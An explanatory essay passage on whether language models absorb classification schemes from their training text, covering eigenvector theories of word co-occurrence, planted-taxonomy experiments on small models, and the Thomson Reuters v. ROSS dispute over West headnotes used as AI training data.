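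Nava and Wyart assume that, on average, the co-occurrence score $M^\star$ of two words depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows. They checked the assumption on the English Wikipedia of November 2023, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The average score fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

As a ratio, this means words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. The ratio falls to about 1.2 at two steps and only 1.05 at three. Individual pairs also vary around these averages. It's a bit surprising that such a weak signal organises anything.

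Their theorem shows why it can, using a perfectly regular tree in which every word has two branches below it, down to some depth. Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged, and so the table of scores too. We can therefore choose the eigenvectors so that each is one of two types. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. The others contrast the two halves of one branch, with positive scores on one side, negative scores on the other and zeros everywhere else. The zeros arise because a word outside the branch is equally far from both halves, so their contributions to its new score cancel.

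As an embedding gains dimensions, it picks up the splits from broad to fine. This order follows from the standard result that adding rows and columns to a symmetric table can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The table that governs the split of a small branch forms one corner of the table that governs the split of a bigger one, so the bigger branch's largest eigenvalue is at least as large.

Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a tree of seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Applying the fitted curve to this tree gives a largest eigenvalue of about 3.5, for a pattern in which all the words have the same sign. The division of plants from animals comes next at 2.7, followed by bird against fish and flower against tree, tied at 1.8. With only two dimensions, "bird" and "fish" would have the same representation.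 But the finer divisions are much stronger here than the dog/car division was in the four disputes, because no other division cuts across them.

### From word2vec to Gemma

To test the prediction on many trees, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 words that had a fairly clear main sense and were single tokens in Gemma 2B, a small open model that Google released in 2024. They drew regular 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree they compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors that the theory predicts, $V_k$, with the leading $k$ that they found in the embeddings, $U_k$:

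$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^{\top}V_k\rVert_F^2.$$

The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and averages $k/15$ if one of them is random. It compares whole sets because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues, such as those for bird against fish and flower against tree, can mix freely, so individual vectors may not match even when the sets span the same space.

The word2vec-style embeddings matched the predictions far better than they did after Nava and Wyart shuffled which word had which numbers. But they built these embeddings directly from the Wikipedia co-occurrence table, keeping 2,048 dimensions, so the test mostly confirms that the table has the structure they assumed.

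Gemma is a harder test because it learned by predicting the next token across three trillion tokens, without being given a co-occurrence table. Nava and Wyart examined its unembedding vectors. Each token has one of these lists of numbers, and the model uses them in its final step to turn its internal state into next-token probabilities. The vectors also matched the predictions much better than the shuffled baseline did. The match still exceeded a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 words within each tree. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 starting words instead of 21, the match exceeded that control for most starting words.

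In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the match was still above the baselines, but by a much smaller margin. Some of the drop may come from the method, which fed the models isolated words such as "Animal" and did not look for the best layer. Still, the theory has been derived for word embeddings, not for the middle layers, where a model does much of its processing of a legal question.

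### Does the hierarchy have a job?

There was already another explanation for hierarchies in language models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a concept should let someone do. Suppose there is a direction in the model's representation space for "animal", and somebody pushes the model's state along it. The next word should become more likely to be about an animal. But the push should not make it more likely to be about a bird than a mammal, or the direction would be a blend of "animal" and "bird". From this requirement they prove that the "animal" direction must be at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". In symbols, with $\ell_w$ as the vector for concept $w$,

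$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{mammal}}),\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

The right-hand condition means that a bird's vector is the animal vector plus something separate that makes it a bird.

Park and colleagues tested this on 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each group's vector from 70% of its words and tried it on the rest. On a scale where 1 means a word belongs to the group and 0 means it doesn't, the held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored about 0. The larger LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

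The right angles are weak evidence that the WordNet groups exist in the model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, applied the same method to nonsense categories of unrelated objects and found much the same geometry, then found it again after replacing the trained vectors with random ones. The method first applies a transformation called whitening, which spreads the word vectors out as evenly as possible, and two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle anyway. The held-out words are better evidence, because this objection doesn't explain why vectors estimated from some of the bird words should also identify the others.

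Nava and Wyart raise a different objection. They built embeddings from the fitted curve, without a language model, and ran Park and colleagues' test for right angles between a parent concept and what its child adds. The angles were again close to 90 degrees, though more scattered than in Gemma. They conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The claim that function doesn't drive the geometry goes further than the experiment, which shows that word counts are enough to produce the pattern but not that nothing else contributes to it in a trained model. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that the geometry "need not" reflect a special mechanism.

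The main difference for inherited categories is that Park and colleagues take the hierarchy of concepts as given and ask how a model would represent it, while Nava and Wyart also propose where the hierarchy comes from. If Nava and Wyart are right, a change in which words people write together should change the model's groupings, without anyone teaching it a scheme.

### The older theory, and the order of learning

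Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, had already explained why a network might learn broad distinctions first. They wanted to understand children, who tend to tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. Their network is simple enough to solve exactly. It gets an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. The table of items and properties breaks down into patterns much like eigenvectors, each with a strength $s$, and the time the network takes to learn a pattern is about

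$$t\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall pace and $\varepsilon$ is the small value at which the pattern starts. Strong patterns come early. If the divisions in the four disputes had strengths of 1.8 and 0.2 in such a network, and both started at 0.001, the network would take about six times as long to learn dog against car as sale against injury. So a model could lack the minority grouping because its training stopped too soon, even with dimensions to spare. (This depends on the network having more than one layer of adjustable weights. With only one, it learns all the patterns at about the same time.)

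A network does not learn every category in its training data. Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold for learning a category hidden in noise, which depends on how many items belong to it, how many features they share and how reliably they share them. The threshold is low. Among 1,000 items with 1,600 features, a network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features. Below the threshold, it does not learn the category at all, so by this theory a model might not learn a doctrine with only a handful of scattered cases.

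They also show that a network doesn't always learn the broadest divisions first. If birds and fish were different enough from each other, and animals as a whole not very different from plants, it would learn the middle level first. It can also learn groupings that cut across a hierarchy, as "male" and "female" cut across species, so their theory fits the dog and the car better than a tree does.

Saxe and colleagues also give a formula for property induction. When the network learns a new fact about item $i$, it extends the fact to item $j$ with strength

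$$\hat y_j=\frac{h_j\cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the items' representations. Apply this to the three-dimensional embedding of the four disputes, and teach it the invented nine-day deadline for complaints about a sick dog. It extends the deadline to the faulty car with strength 0.9, to the dog bite with strength 0.1 and to the car injury not at all. In two dimensions the faulty car gets the full strength of 1, and the two injuries get about 0.05 each. This is inheritance in the strong sense, with the majority's grouping doing most of the work.

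Nava and Wyart's version is more relevant to a chatbot because it needs only running text, while Saxe and colleagues' network needs a teacher to supply each item's properties.

### WordNet is a yardstick

All the tests on Gemma use WordNet to decide which groupings are correct. A word in WordNet can have several parents, but Nava and Wyart gave each word only one, so that the result would be a tree, and dropped words without a clear main sense. These choices are reasonable for testing a theorem about trees, but they remove the cases that matter most in the dispute over West's index, where one thing belongs under two headings and somebody has to choose between them.

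A test based on existing categories also can't detect groupings outside them. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) looked for groupings without using WordNet, in language models that fill in a missing word in a sentence. They had the models complete templates about which animals can do what, and treated any set of animals together with all the abilities they share as a concept. Some of these concepts, such as birds that both swim and hunt, have no common name. A model could also organise part of the law into groupings that have no common name, and a test against West's headings would miss them.

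Xiong and Staab also suggest that a model could learn a category either from a definition ("an eagle is a raptor") or from shared descriptions, such as that eagles and owls both fly and hunt. They think models learn mostly in the second way, because definitions are rare outside encyclopaedias and handbooks. Nava and Wyart, however, took their counts from an encyclopaedia. An article that opens by calling an owl a bird puts the two words close together, so their curve may be steeper than it would be for novels or emails. Legal writing includes plenty of both kinds of text, since treatises define terms and briefs mostly use them without defining them.

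Another gap is that the tests on Gemma use single words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a name of more than one token, such as Babe Ruth, and extends the study of hierarchies to such names and across a model's layers. The method can't handle "implied warranty of merchantability" either, and a whole dispute is even further from a single word. The four-dispute table assumed that cases have similarities in the way words do.

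The bigger problem is causation. West's scheme can reach a model through ordinary text only if the scheme affects which concepts lawyers mention together, and those patterns affect the model. Nava and Wyart provide fairly good evidence of the second step for word vectors, but none of the first. Wikipedia's editors mention birds near animals because birds are animals, not because WordNet groups them that way, and WordNet's creators grouped them for the same reason. A legal scheme may likewise match legal text because both reflect real relationships between legal concepts. Two models trained on different text may also match each other for this reason, whichever index the writers of that text used. Experiments with invented words, such as the one by Sobotka and colleagues, avoid this problem.

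## Do language models learn a taxonomy planted in their training text?

Researchers can test whether a model takes its groupings from its training text by planting a grouping there. They invent some entities, write sentences that build a taxonomy of them (a classification scheme whose broad groups divide into narrower ones), and mix the sentences into the training text. If the model then generalises by that taxonomy, it can only have learned it from those sentences. In October 2026 Sobotka and colleagues reported that models do generalise this way, although the models were small and the taxonomy was much neater than any real one.

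### Robins, sparrows and invented words

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect the same of sparrows more than of whales. *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) studied this kind of property induction with short arguments, such as "Grizzly bears love onions, so all bears love onions." In its model, an argument is stronger if the things in the premise resemble the things in the conclusion, and also if they resemble the other members of the narrowest category that covers both. That category is birds for robins and sparrows but animals for robins and whales, and a robin is much like most birds but not much like most animals.

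Sesamoid bones are a good choice because few people know anything about them. Someone who knew which animals have them would recall the answer, and a psychologist would learn nothing about that person's categories. Recall is a bigger problem with language models, whose training text may well include an anatomy book, so the experimenter has to invent the property.

An experimenter who invents the animals as well as their properties writes every sentence about them that the model is ever given. Psychologists, by contrast, have to guess at the taxonomy people use, because people already know what a bird is from a lifetime of experience that nobody can measure.

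Psychologists disagree about whether property induction requires categories. Steven Sloman proposed in 1993 that people only compare features. A model might likewise extend a fact from one entity to another because they have similar features, without representing any group that contains both. On either account, the training text determines which facts the model extends to which entities, so the difference matters less for inheritance than it may seem.

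### A tree with eight entities

Sobotka and colleagues arranged eight entities in a tree with two halves, each containing two pairs. Every branching point, including the top, has two properties that all the entities below it share. Two entities therefore share six properties if they are in the same pair, four if they are in the same half but different pairs, and two if they are in different halves. The entities have names like "bisder" and "ruper", and each property is a verb with an adverb, so a training sentence might read "hodger gruffres branely". The sentences follow thirty templates, some of them wordy ("Those familiar with hodger know it is prone to...").

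No sentence named a category or stated that two entities were alike. Each sequence of sentences about shared properties included all eight entities in random order, so on average an entity's name appeared no closer to its partner's name than to any other. Only their shared properties linked the partners. This reasonably imitates legal text without key numbers, where the sick dog and the faulty car may never appear in the same brief but lawyers write "warranty" about both.

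The experimenters mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining of models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The Pythia models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the OLMo 2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion. Most experiments used the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the smaller OLMo 2, each taken from partway through its original training. Each training step used 28 sequences from the model's usual text and four from the taxonomy. The taxonomy sequences were short, so they supplied only about 2 to 4% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the experimenters removed the taxonomy sentences and continued training on ordinary text for another 5,000.

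The experimenters gave one entity an extra property, the probe, and withheld it from that entity's partner, the target. As controls, they gave each of the six entities outside the pair an extra property of its own. Each of these seven properties appeared in the training text with only one entity, and none appeared with the target. They then tested whether the model predicts the probe for the target more strongly than it predicts the control properties.

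### Measuring how far a fact spreads

The induction advantage answers this with a single number:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\ln p_k(a)-\frac{\ln p_k(b_1)+\dots+\ln p_k(b_m)}{m}\right].$$

$a$ is the probe, and $b_1$ to $b_m$ are the controls. There are $n$ sentence templates, and $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to a property after template $k$, with the target's name filled in. The score is the log-probability of the probe minus the average log-probability of the controls, averaged over the templates. A model that has learned the new properties but not the grouping should score about zero.

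Suppose, for illustration, that there are two templates and two controls. After the first template, the model gives the probe a probability of 0.08 and the controls 0.02 and 0.005. The controls' natural logs average −4.6, which is the log of 0.01, so the probe's log exceeds their average by the log of 8, or about 2.1. After the second template, the probe's probability is 0.02 and the controls' are unchanged, so the difference is about 0.7. The induction advantage is the average of the two differences, about 1.4, which means the probe is typically four times as probable for the target as a control is.

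The actual experiments used twelve templates and six controls. They also supplied the verb and compared only the adverbs, all of which had the same number of tokens. They were designed this way partly because invented words can carry associations from real ones. One entity name, "cokol", resembles *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon, and some names made the results unstable in early trials.

### Did the facts spread along the tree?

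In both main models, the probe became most probable for the entity that had it in training, less probable for that entity's partner, and the controls were least probable. The models had therefore learned more than the individual facts, because they extended a new fact to the partner more strongly than facts from elsewhere in the tree. Ten of the twelve test templates did not appear in training, so the models were not just completing familiar sentences. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, with new words in new positions on the tree each time.

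The most important check was to remove only the shared properties. The probe was then no more probable for the target than the controls were, so the spreading depended on the shared properties and not on any resemblance between the names.

The tree also appeared in the models' representations. On average, the deeper in the tree two entities' shared group was, the more similar their representations were. The experimenters then used a clustering method that matches the most similar entities into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. It recovered the planted tree exactly from OLMo 2 and almost exactly from Pythia, but from neither before the taxonomy training. The method always produces a balanced tree, so only the placement of the entities is evidence of what the models learned. There are 315 ways to arrange eight entities in such a tree, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, even though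 the published trees come from one run per model. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's theory predicted this pattern for much simpler networks trained on tables of properties, and this experiment found it in models trained on running text.

With a few exceptions, models also generalised better along the new taxonomy when they were taken from later in their original training and so had already seen more ordinary text.

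Once the taxonomy sentences stopped, both the facts and the grouping faded within a few hundred training steps. This suggests that a dominant scheme has an advantage beyond its initial effect, because ordinary legal text keeps supplying evidence for it, while evidence for a scheme found in a few treatises appears only occasionally. But the fading was probably faster than it would be for most real subjects, because real pretraining doesn't usually concentrate a subject in one stretch and then drop it.

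### Why larger models did worse

Given the same taxonomy sentences, larger models had a smaller induction advantage. The 70-million-parameter model had the largest advantage of the Pythia models, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a larger one than the 7-billion-parameter version. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can memorise every fact separately before there is much pressure to group the entities, while a small model has to store the facts more compactly. In support of this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and generalised more slowly.

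These results don't show that today's much larger chatbots fail to generalise by category. Developers normally train bigger models on more data, but here the data stayed the same. Each model also kept the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model's numbers) from its original training, so the models differed in more than size. Larger models usually have lower learning rates, which could explain why the larger models here generalised more slowly, but not why they memorised faster.

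Size had a different effect in LECAT, Mun and colleagues' study of category knowledge, where larger models were better at extending "fast" from airplanes to red airplanes. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can get red airplanes right by repeating a memorised rule about airplanes and ignoring "red". The prompt "ruper chubbles" doesn't indicate which other entity is relevant, so a model needs to have learned the connection.

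### Replacing one taxonomy with another

Legal categories and the indexes that record them change. To test the effect of such a change, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one taxonomy and then on a second that used the same entity names but separated entities that had been grouped together. Generalisation along the old grouping gradually disappeared, but the models learned the new grouping less well than models that started from the same point and were trained only on the second taxonomy.

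The experimenters attribute this to interference from the old categories, which seems plausible, but some of it could come from leftover facts about individual entities. A model that partly retains what it learned about "ruper" will give some probability to ruper's old properties, whether or not it retains which entity was ruper's partner. Repeating the experiment with a first phase that uses the same names but no shared properties would separate the two explanations.

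A prompt changed the grouping more easily. The 1-billion-parameter models learned one taxonomy in training, and then a prompt listed the same entities' properties under a different one. After a few repetitions of the list, the models extended a new fact about an entity more strongly to the one grouped with it in the prompt than to the one grouped with it in training. Each repetition stated every property in the rival taxonomy, so the models saw somewhat more than a few examples. The 160-million-parameter Pythia could not be tested this way because it failed to copy a property from the prompt when an entity reappeared.

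Categories that a model has used throughout its training are harder to override. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the days of the week, which language models tend to represent in a circle. They arranged the days in a circle in scrambled order and gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a long series of pairs of neighbouring days from that circle. With enough pairs, the model's answers followed the new order. But the two strongest patterns of variation in its representations still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth.

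David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, overrode the usual order of the days of the week more completely by stating a new order as a rule and declaring that the usual one did not apply. They measured how well the distances between the days in a model's representations matched each order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. In a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the match was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also switched to the new order, but a 9-billion-parameter one kept the usual order, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly formed the new one.

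The result also depends on where in the model researchers look. David and Fomin still found the ordinary order of the week in the large Gemma model at the day's name, but by the end of the prompt the new order had replaced it. So a model may keep its old grouping and still answer by the new one. The new order was also harder to use. When asked for the day several steps after Monday, the two large models often failed if they had to answer at once, but were nearly always right when the prompt had them work one step at a time.

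The planted taxonomy was relatively easy to override, since the models had trained on it for only a few thousand steps. A lawyer who wants a chatbot to treat the mangy dog as an animal, and not as defective goods, is probably in a situation closer to the weekday experiments. Stating the grouping in the prompt will probably produce answers that follow it, at least from a large model, but the lawyer can do this only for groupings they have noticed.

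### Rules, examples and exceptions

Every sentence about the planted taxonomy had the basic form "this entity has that property." Real text also describes individual members of a category, mentions exceptions, and explains when a rule holds. Mun and colleagues asked in November 2026 whether these differences affect what a model learns.

The 199 pairs in the tests on open models include objects ("lemons, yellow") and stereotypes about nationalities and genders, where overgeneralising does the most obvious harm. The largest models did no better than chance with helpful contexts, and models of every size did badly on two other comparisons. They gave "fast" a lower probability for airplanes with broken engines than for airplanes with an irrelevant detail only 45 to 58% of the time, which is about chance. They gave it a higher probability for airplanes with broken engines than in an outright contradiction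 ("slow airplanes are fast") only 10 to 24% of the time.

The second figure is too far below chance for ignorance to explain it. The cause may be that "slow" and "fast" often appear near each other in text, so a prompt containing "slow" makes "fast" more probable whatever the sentence means. If so, the low score reflects co-occurrence more than a poor grasp of airplanes.

To connect these results with the training data, Mun and colleagues took up to 4,000 excerpts per pair from the models' training text and had another language model sort them by how they expressed the category. Pairs whose feature mostly appeared in bare, rule-like statements tended to score worse, but this correlation was not statistically significant in any model. "Blueberries are rich in antioxidants" was one of the worst, and 67% of its excerpts were bare statements, against a median of 0.7% across all pairs. Pairs such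 as "scissors, dangerous" did well, and their excerpts more often described circumstances, such as those that make scissors dangerous. The correlations between how the excerpts expressed the category and how well the models scored were weak, mostly below 0.2 in size.

The better evidence comes from a model with 68 million parameters that they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. They invented two categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast, and added stories about them at intervals of 100 training samples. Each version of the model got a different kind of story:

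- **Bare rules.** The story repeats that valins are poor.
- **Individual members.** Lila, Max and Sam are all valins, and all poor, but otherwise different.
- **Exceptions.** Tara is a valin and is not poor, and the story gives no reason.
- **Contexts.** A flood makes the valins poor, or a prize means that they no longer are.

Two more versions got all the kinds together, one in random order and one arranged from easy to hard.

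The model trained on bare rules kept the default most often. It scored "fast" at least as high for plain pezzdens as for blue ones in 90% of comparisons, but scored "fast" higher for pezzdens with new engines in only 3%. The model trained on contexts showed the opposite pattern, with 35% and 62% respectively. After training on exceptions, the default survived in only 17% of comparisons. The models also wrote different stories. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a valin", the version trained on bare rules soon made its valin poor. The version trained on all the kinds, ordered from easy to hard, wrote about Nira, who had many toys and a big, shiny car.

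The random mixture had the best overall pass rate, at 51%, compared with 47% for bare rules, 45% for individual members and about 40% for exceptions. This supports the advice to vary how training text expresses a category, but the advantage is small. Random guessing would score about 50%, so even the best version did little better than chance overall. The confidence intervals come from successive snapshots of each model late in its training, so they reflect how much the scores varied between snapshots but not how much a second training run would have differed. Part of the 3% may be a ceiling effect, as with the larger open models.

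The difference between bare rules and contexts is still large enough to suggest that headnotes may be a poor way to learn legal categories. A headnote leaves out most of the facts, and many headnotes under one key number repeat nearly the same rule. A model that learned warranties mainly from headnotes might state the rule well but be bad at noticing the facts that make a claim stronger or weaker. An encyclopaedia that opens each article with a definition could have a similar effect. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies trained a model on either kind of text. The comparison is also inexact, because headnotes often keep a few facts and the opinions behind them describe the facts at length. A model trained on both gets something more like the mixture.

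### How far this is from a real corpus

In a real corpus, most categories would make up far less than 2 to 4% of the text. Sobotka and colleagues tested a lower share by putting much more text in each training step, which reduced the taxonomy to about 0.1% of the tokens. The partner still ranked above the other entities, but the effect was weaker and took longer to appear. However, the model still saw the same four sequences of taxonomy sentences at every step. When the researchers spread the sentences more thinly, the models failed to learn even the individual facts, so there was nothing to generalise.

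*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found a similar threshold with a different planted task, comparing two entities, in models with 163 million parameters. The models never learned the correct method when the task made up 0.01% of the training data, but they did at 1%. If legal categories have a threshold like this, a model could learn the broad division between contracts and torts without ever learning a doctrine that appears in a few dozen opinions. Larger models might need less exposure to learn the facts, but given the size result above, they might also only memorise them.

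The planted taxonomy was also very tidy, with one place for each entity and no exceptions. Its designers expect a larger or messier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, which seems likely if the mess is only noise. Overlapping categories are a harder case. The mangy dog belongs with faulty goods for some purposes and with other dogs for others. A model that learns a time limit for complaints about the dog should extend it to the used car, but it should extend a new finding about mange to the other dogs. The experiment can't show whether a model would keep these groupings separate, because each of its entities was grouped with others in only one way.

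Models can also have good categories in one everyday field and poor ones in another. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) had models name, in Italian, types of 187 common things, such as pasta or dogs. On average, 85% of the foods they named occurred in a large collection of Italian text, but only 52% of the plants did. The names that did not occur there included plausible inventions such as a "white Scotch fir". The models tested were older ones.

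The largest gap is that the two planted taxonomies came one after the other, whereas legal training text mixes West's grouping with those of the treatises and everyone else. In the nearest experiment, Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both right and wrong answers. When the wrong answers were random, the larger models somewhat favoured the right ones. When the wrong answers all followed one false rule and were as common as the right ones, the models generally showed no preference for the right ones.

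When the false rule supplied 60% of the answers, models favoured it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. These figures measure how often a model favoured the more common system, not how strongly. Rival classification schemes are more like consistent rules than random errors, which suggests that a model trained on two of them would lean towards the more common one, even if the other were better. But a model might instead learn both groupings and use each where it fits, since the mangy dog can be indexed under two headings without contradiction, whereas a sum has only one right answer. None of these experiments tests this by mixing two taxonomies of the same entities in one body of text.

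## Do real systems follow the reference schemes of law and psychiatry?

Small models can pick up a taxonomy that researchers plant in their training text. It is harder to find out whether the systems lawyers and doctors use have picked up their professions' taxonomies. In law, the record of a copyright suit shows how the work of West's editors got into one AI system, but not how that system then sorted cases. In psychiatry, researchers have measured how models sort mental-health problems, but they can't tell where the sorting came from.

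### How headnotes became training questions

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence, the start-up that Thomson Reuters sued over its headnotes. They wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's plain question with passages from some ten million court opinions. The engine wrote no text of its own. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2023), notes that ROSS wanted to "avoid human intermediated materials".

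The program needed examples to learn what a good answer looks like. ROSS asked to license Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies would compete. ROSS then hired a legal research company, LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the appeals judge, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), describes how the drafters worked. They used thousands of West headnotes to frame the memos' questions. Under each question they put four to six passages from court opinions, with at least one in each of four grades. A "great" passage answered the question completely, a "good" one mostly, a "topical" one somewhat and an "irrelevant" one not at all. The passages they graded "great" were most often those West had already linked to the headnote.

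The real questions are under seal, so Bibas (2025) made up an example in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. In it, according to the headnote, originality in copyright means independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity, and the memo's question is whether it does. ROSS's lawyer told the court that the company used 80% of the memos for training and the rest to check the results.

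ROSS's search engine was therefore trained on West's judgments of relevance. West's editors had decided which paragraph of an opinion made a given point of law, and the program learned to reproduce those matches. Headnotes never appeared in ROSS's search results, so a lawyer using the engine would have had no sign of West's influence.

But a program could learn these matches without learning how West divides the law, because each match links a headnote to a passage in the same opinion, whereas key numbers group different opinions together. The program could still have learned West's grouping from the other passages if the drafters found them by clicking on the headnote's key number. For a headnote about the warranty on a dog sold with mange, a drafter who followed the key number would find cases about toasters and used cars for the good and topical passages, and might take the irrelevant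 one from a dog-bite case. The program would then learn that the toaster case is closer to the question than the dog-bite case. If the drafter had searched the full text for "dog" instead, the program would have learned a different grouping.

The suit was about copying, so neither side needed to know which of these happened. Nobody measured whether ROSS's system grouped cases as West does, and nobody is likely to now, because the company has shut down. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Authors Alliance, says the cost of the suit forced it to close.

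ROSS came closer to using the scheme itself in a side project. LegalEase sent it a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System, and ROSS admits it "considered" them when it drew up 38 topics of its own for an experimental classifier, which it later abandoned. LegalEase also sent 500 opinions with headnotes and key numbers, but ROSS says it did nothing with them. In 2025 the two sides still disagreed about whether and how ROSS had used the Key Number System.

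Thomson Reuters needed no licence to use its own headnotes. It used them to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw, as Montgomery-Reeves mentions in passing. If any system in use follows West's categories, WestSearch Plus is a likely one, because Thomson Reuters owns every headnote and its key number.

### What the courts decided about West's choices

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the trial judge's ruling, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without a licence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. However, ROSS's engine was not a chatbot, and Bibas had stressed in 2025 that he was ruling only on AI that doesn't write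 new content.

The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes, though Thomson Reuters had accused ROSS of copying 21,787. The smaller number is closer to a legal minimum than to the full extent of West's influence on the system. Bibas started from headnotes that ROSS's own expert had rated as close to a memo question but not to the text of the opinion. He compared them one by one and kept those for which no reasonable jury could doubt the copying.

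Bibas's method also leaves out any headnote that repeats the judge's sentence word for word, even though an editor chose that sentence from a long opinion. Yet he compares the editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut away. For a system that learns which passage answers which question, the choice of passage probably matters more than the wording of the headnote.

Bibas had also held in 2025 that the Key Number System was original. The appeals court had agreed to consider that question too, but did not address it because ROSS never argued the point in its briefs. Bibas wrote that a publisher could sensibly divide the law into broader or narrower topics in many ways, and that it was enough that Thomson Reuters chose one of them. In the older dispute about West, Berring had complained that lawyers forgot that anyone had made a choice. Thomson Reuters was now insisting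 that it had made one, because its copyright depended on it.

The bar for originality is very low, so clearing it does not show that West's scheme is unusual. Bibas thought the scheme cleared it even if a computer program made most of the assignments and the main topics matched ordinary law school courses.

Authors Alliance objected to nearly all of this. It argued mainly from the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are only a few natural ways to express an idea. A good headnote states a point of law briefly and accurately, which in the group's view leaves little room for creativity. The group also objected that ROSS's users never saw the headnotes. It called the judge's finding of harm to a market for AI training data circular, because on his reasoning ROSS had created that market by training on the data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,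 argued to the appeals court that any copyright in the headnotes was "extraordinarily thin", as Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reports. After the appeal, Authors Alliance again argued that the court was wrong about merger, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

If the merger argument is right that there is only one sensible way to state a point of law, then a system trained on headnotes learns about the law and hardly anything about West. This is plausible for the wording of a headnote but less plausible for how it is filed, because Mart found that matching headnotes from West and LexisNexis led to different sets of cases.

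### What general models could have learned from

General chatbots are trained on much more text than ROSS's program was, and a lot of case law is now free to use. Harvard Law School's library scanned roughly 40 million pages of court decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Making the Public Record Public* reports that researchers, the public and AI models can freely access the resulting seven million decisions.

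Most of the modern cases come without publishers' headnotes. Caselaw Access Project's *What data do we have?*, Harvard's description of the collection, explains that a contractor redacted the headnotes in volumes still under copyright. Later additions from the legal research company Fastcase also lack them. The same cases are in CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Free Law Project's *Why are there redactions in the case law scans?* says that people drew boxes over the editorial material in Harvard's scans, while a machine-learning tool called Blackletter blacks it out in newer ones. Palin (2026), in *Scanning America's Case Law*, announced that Free Law Project had scanned more than 200,000 pages published since Harvard stopped scanning, and hoped to reach 2.5 million by the autumn.

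The libraries did this because of copyright, and it removes less of West's influence than one might expect. Some headnotes must survive, because Harvard's contractor redacted only the volumes still under copyright. The surviving headnotes could include some with West's Key Numbers, since that system dates from 1908. However, the collection leaves out regional reporters, which were West's main product, unless a court had made them its official reports. So most of the surviving headnotes are probably by other publishers or by the courts' own reporters.

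The redactions also leave most of the words in place. In its guidelines, West tells editors to follow the court's language in general, so much of a headnote's content also appears in the opinion. The redactions remove the heading and the editor's choice of sentence. If the index affected which precedents judges cited together, those citations are still there. People have also paraphrased headnotes for decades in briefs, law-firm articles and student outlines. Nobody redacts these paraphrases, so they remain available too, at least where they are on the open web.

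ROSS's experience suggests that an index's categories could also reach a model through the people hired to produce its training data. ROSS had evidence that it never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw, but LegalEase gave its lawyers a guide to making questions from headnotes. A chatbot developer who pays lawyers to write or grade answers during post-training could be in the same position. The lawyers will look things up wherever they usually do, and the developer may never learn which index they used.

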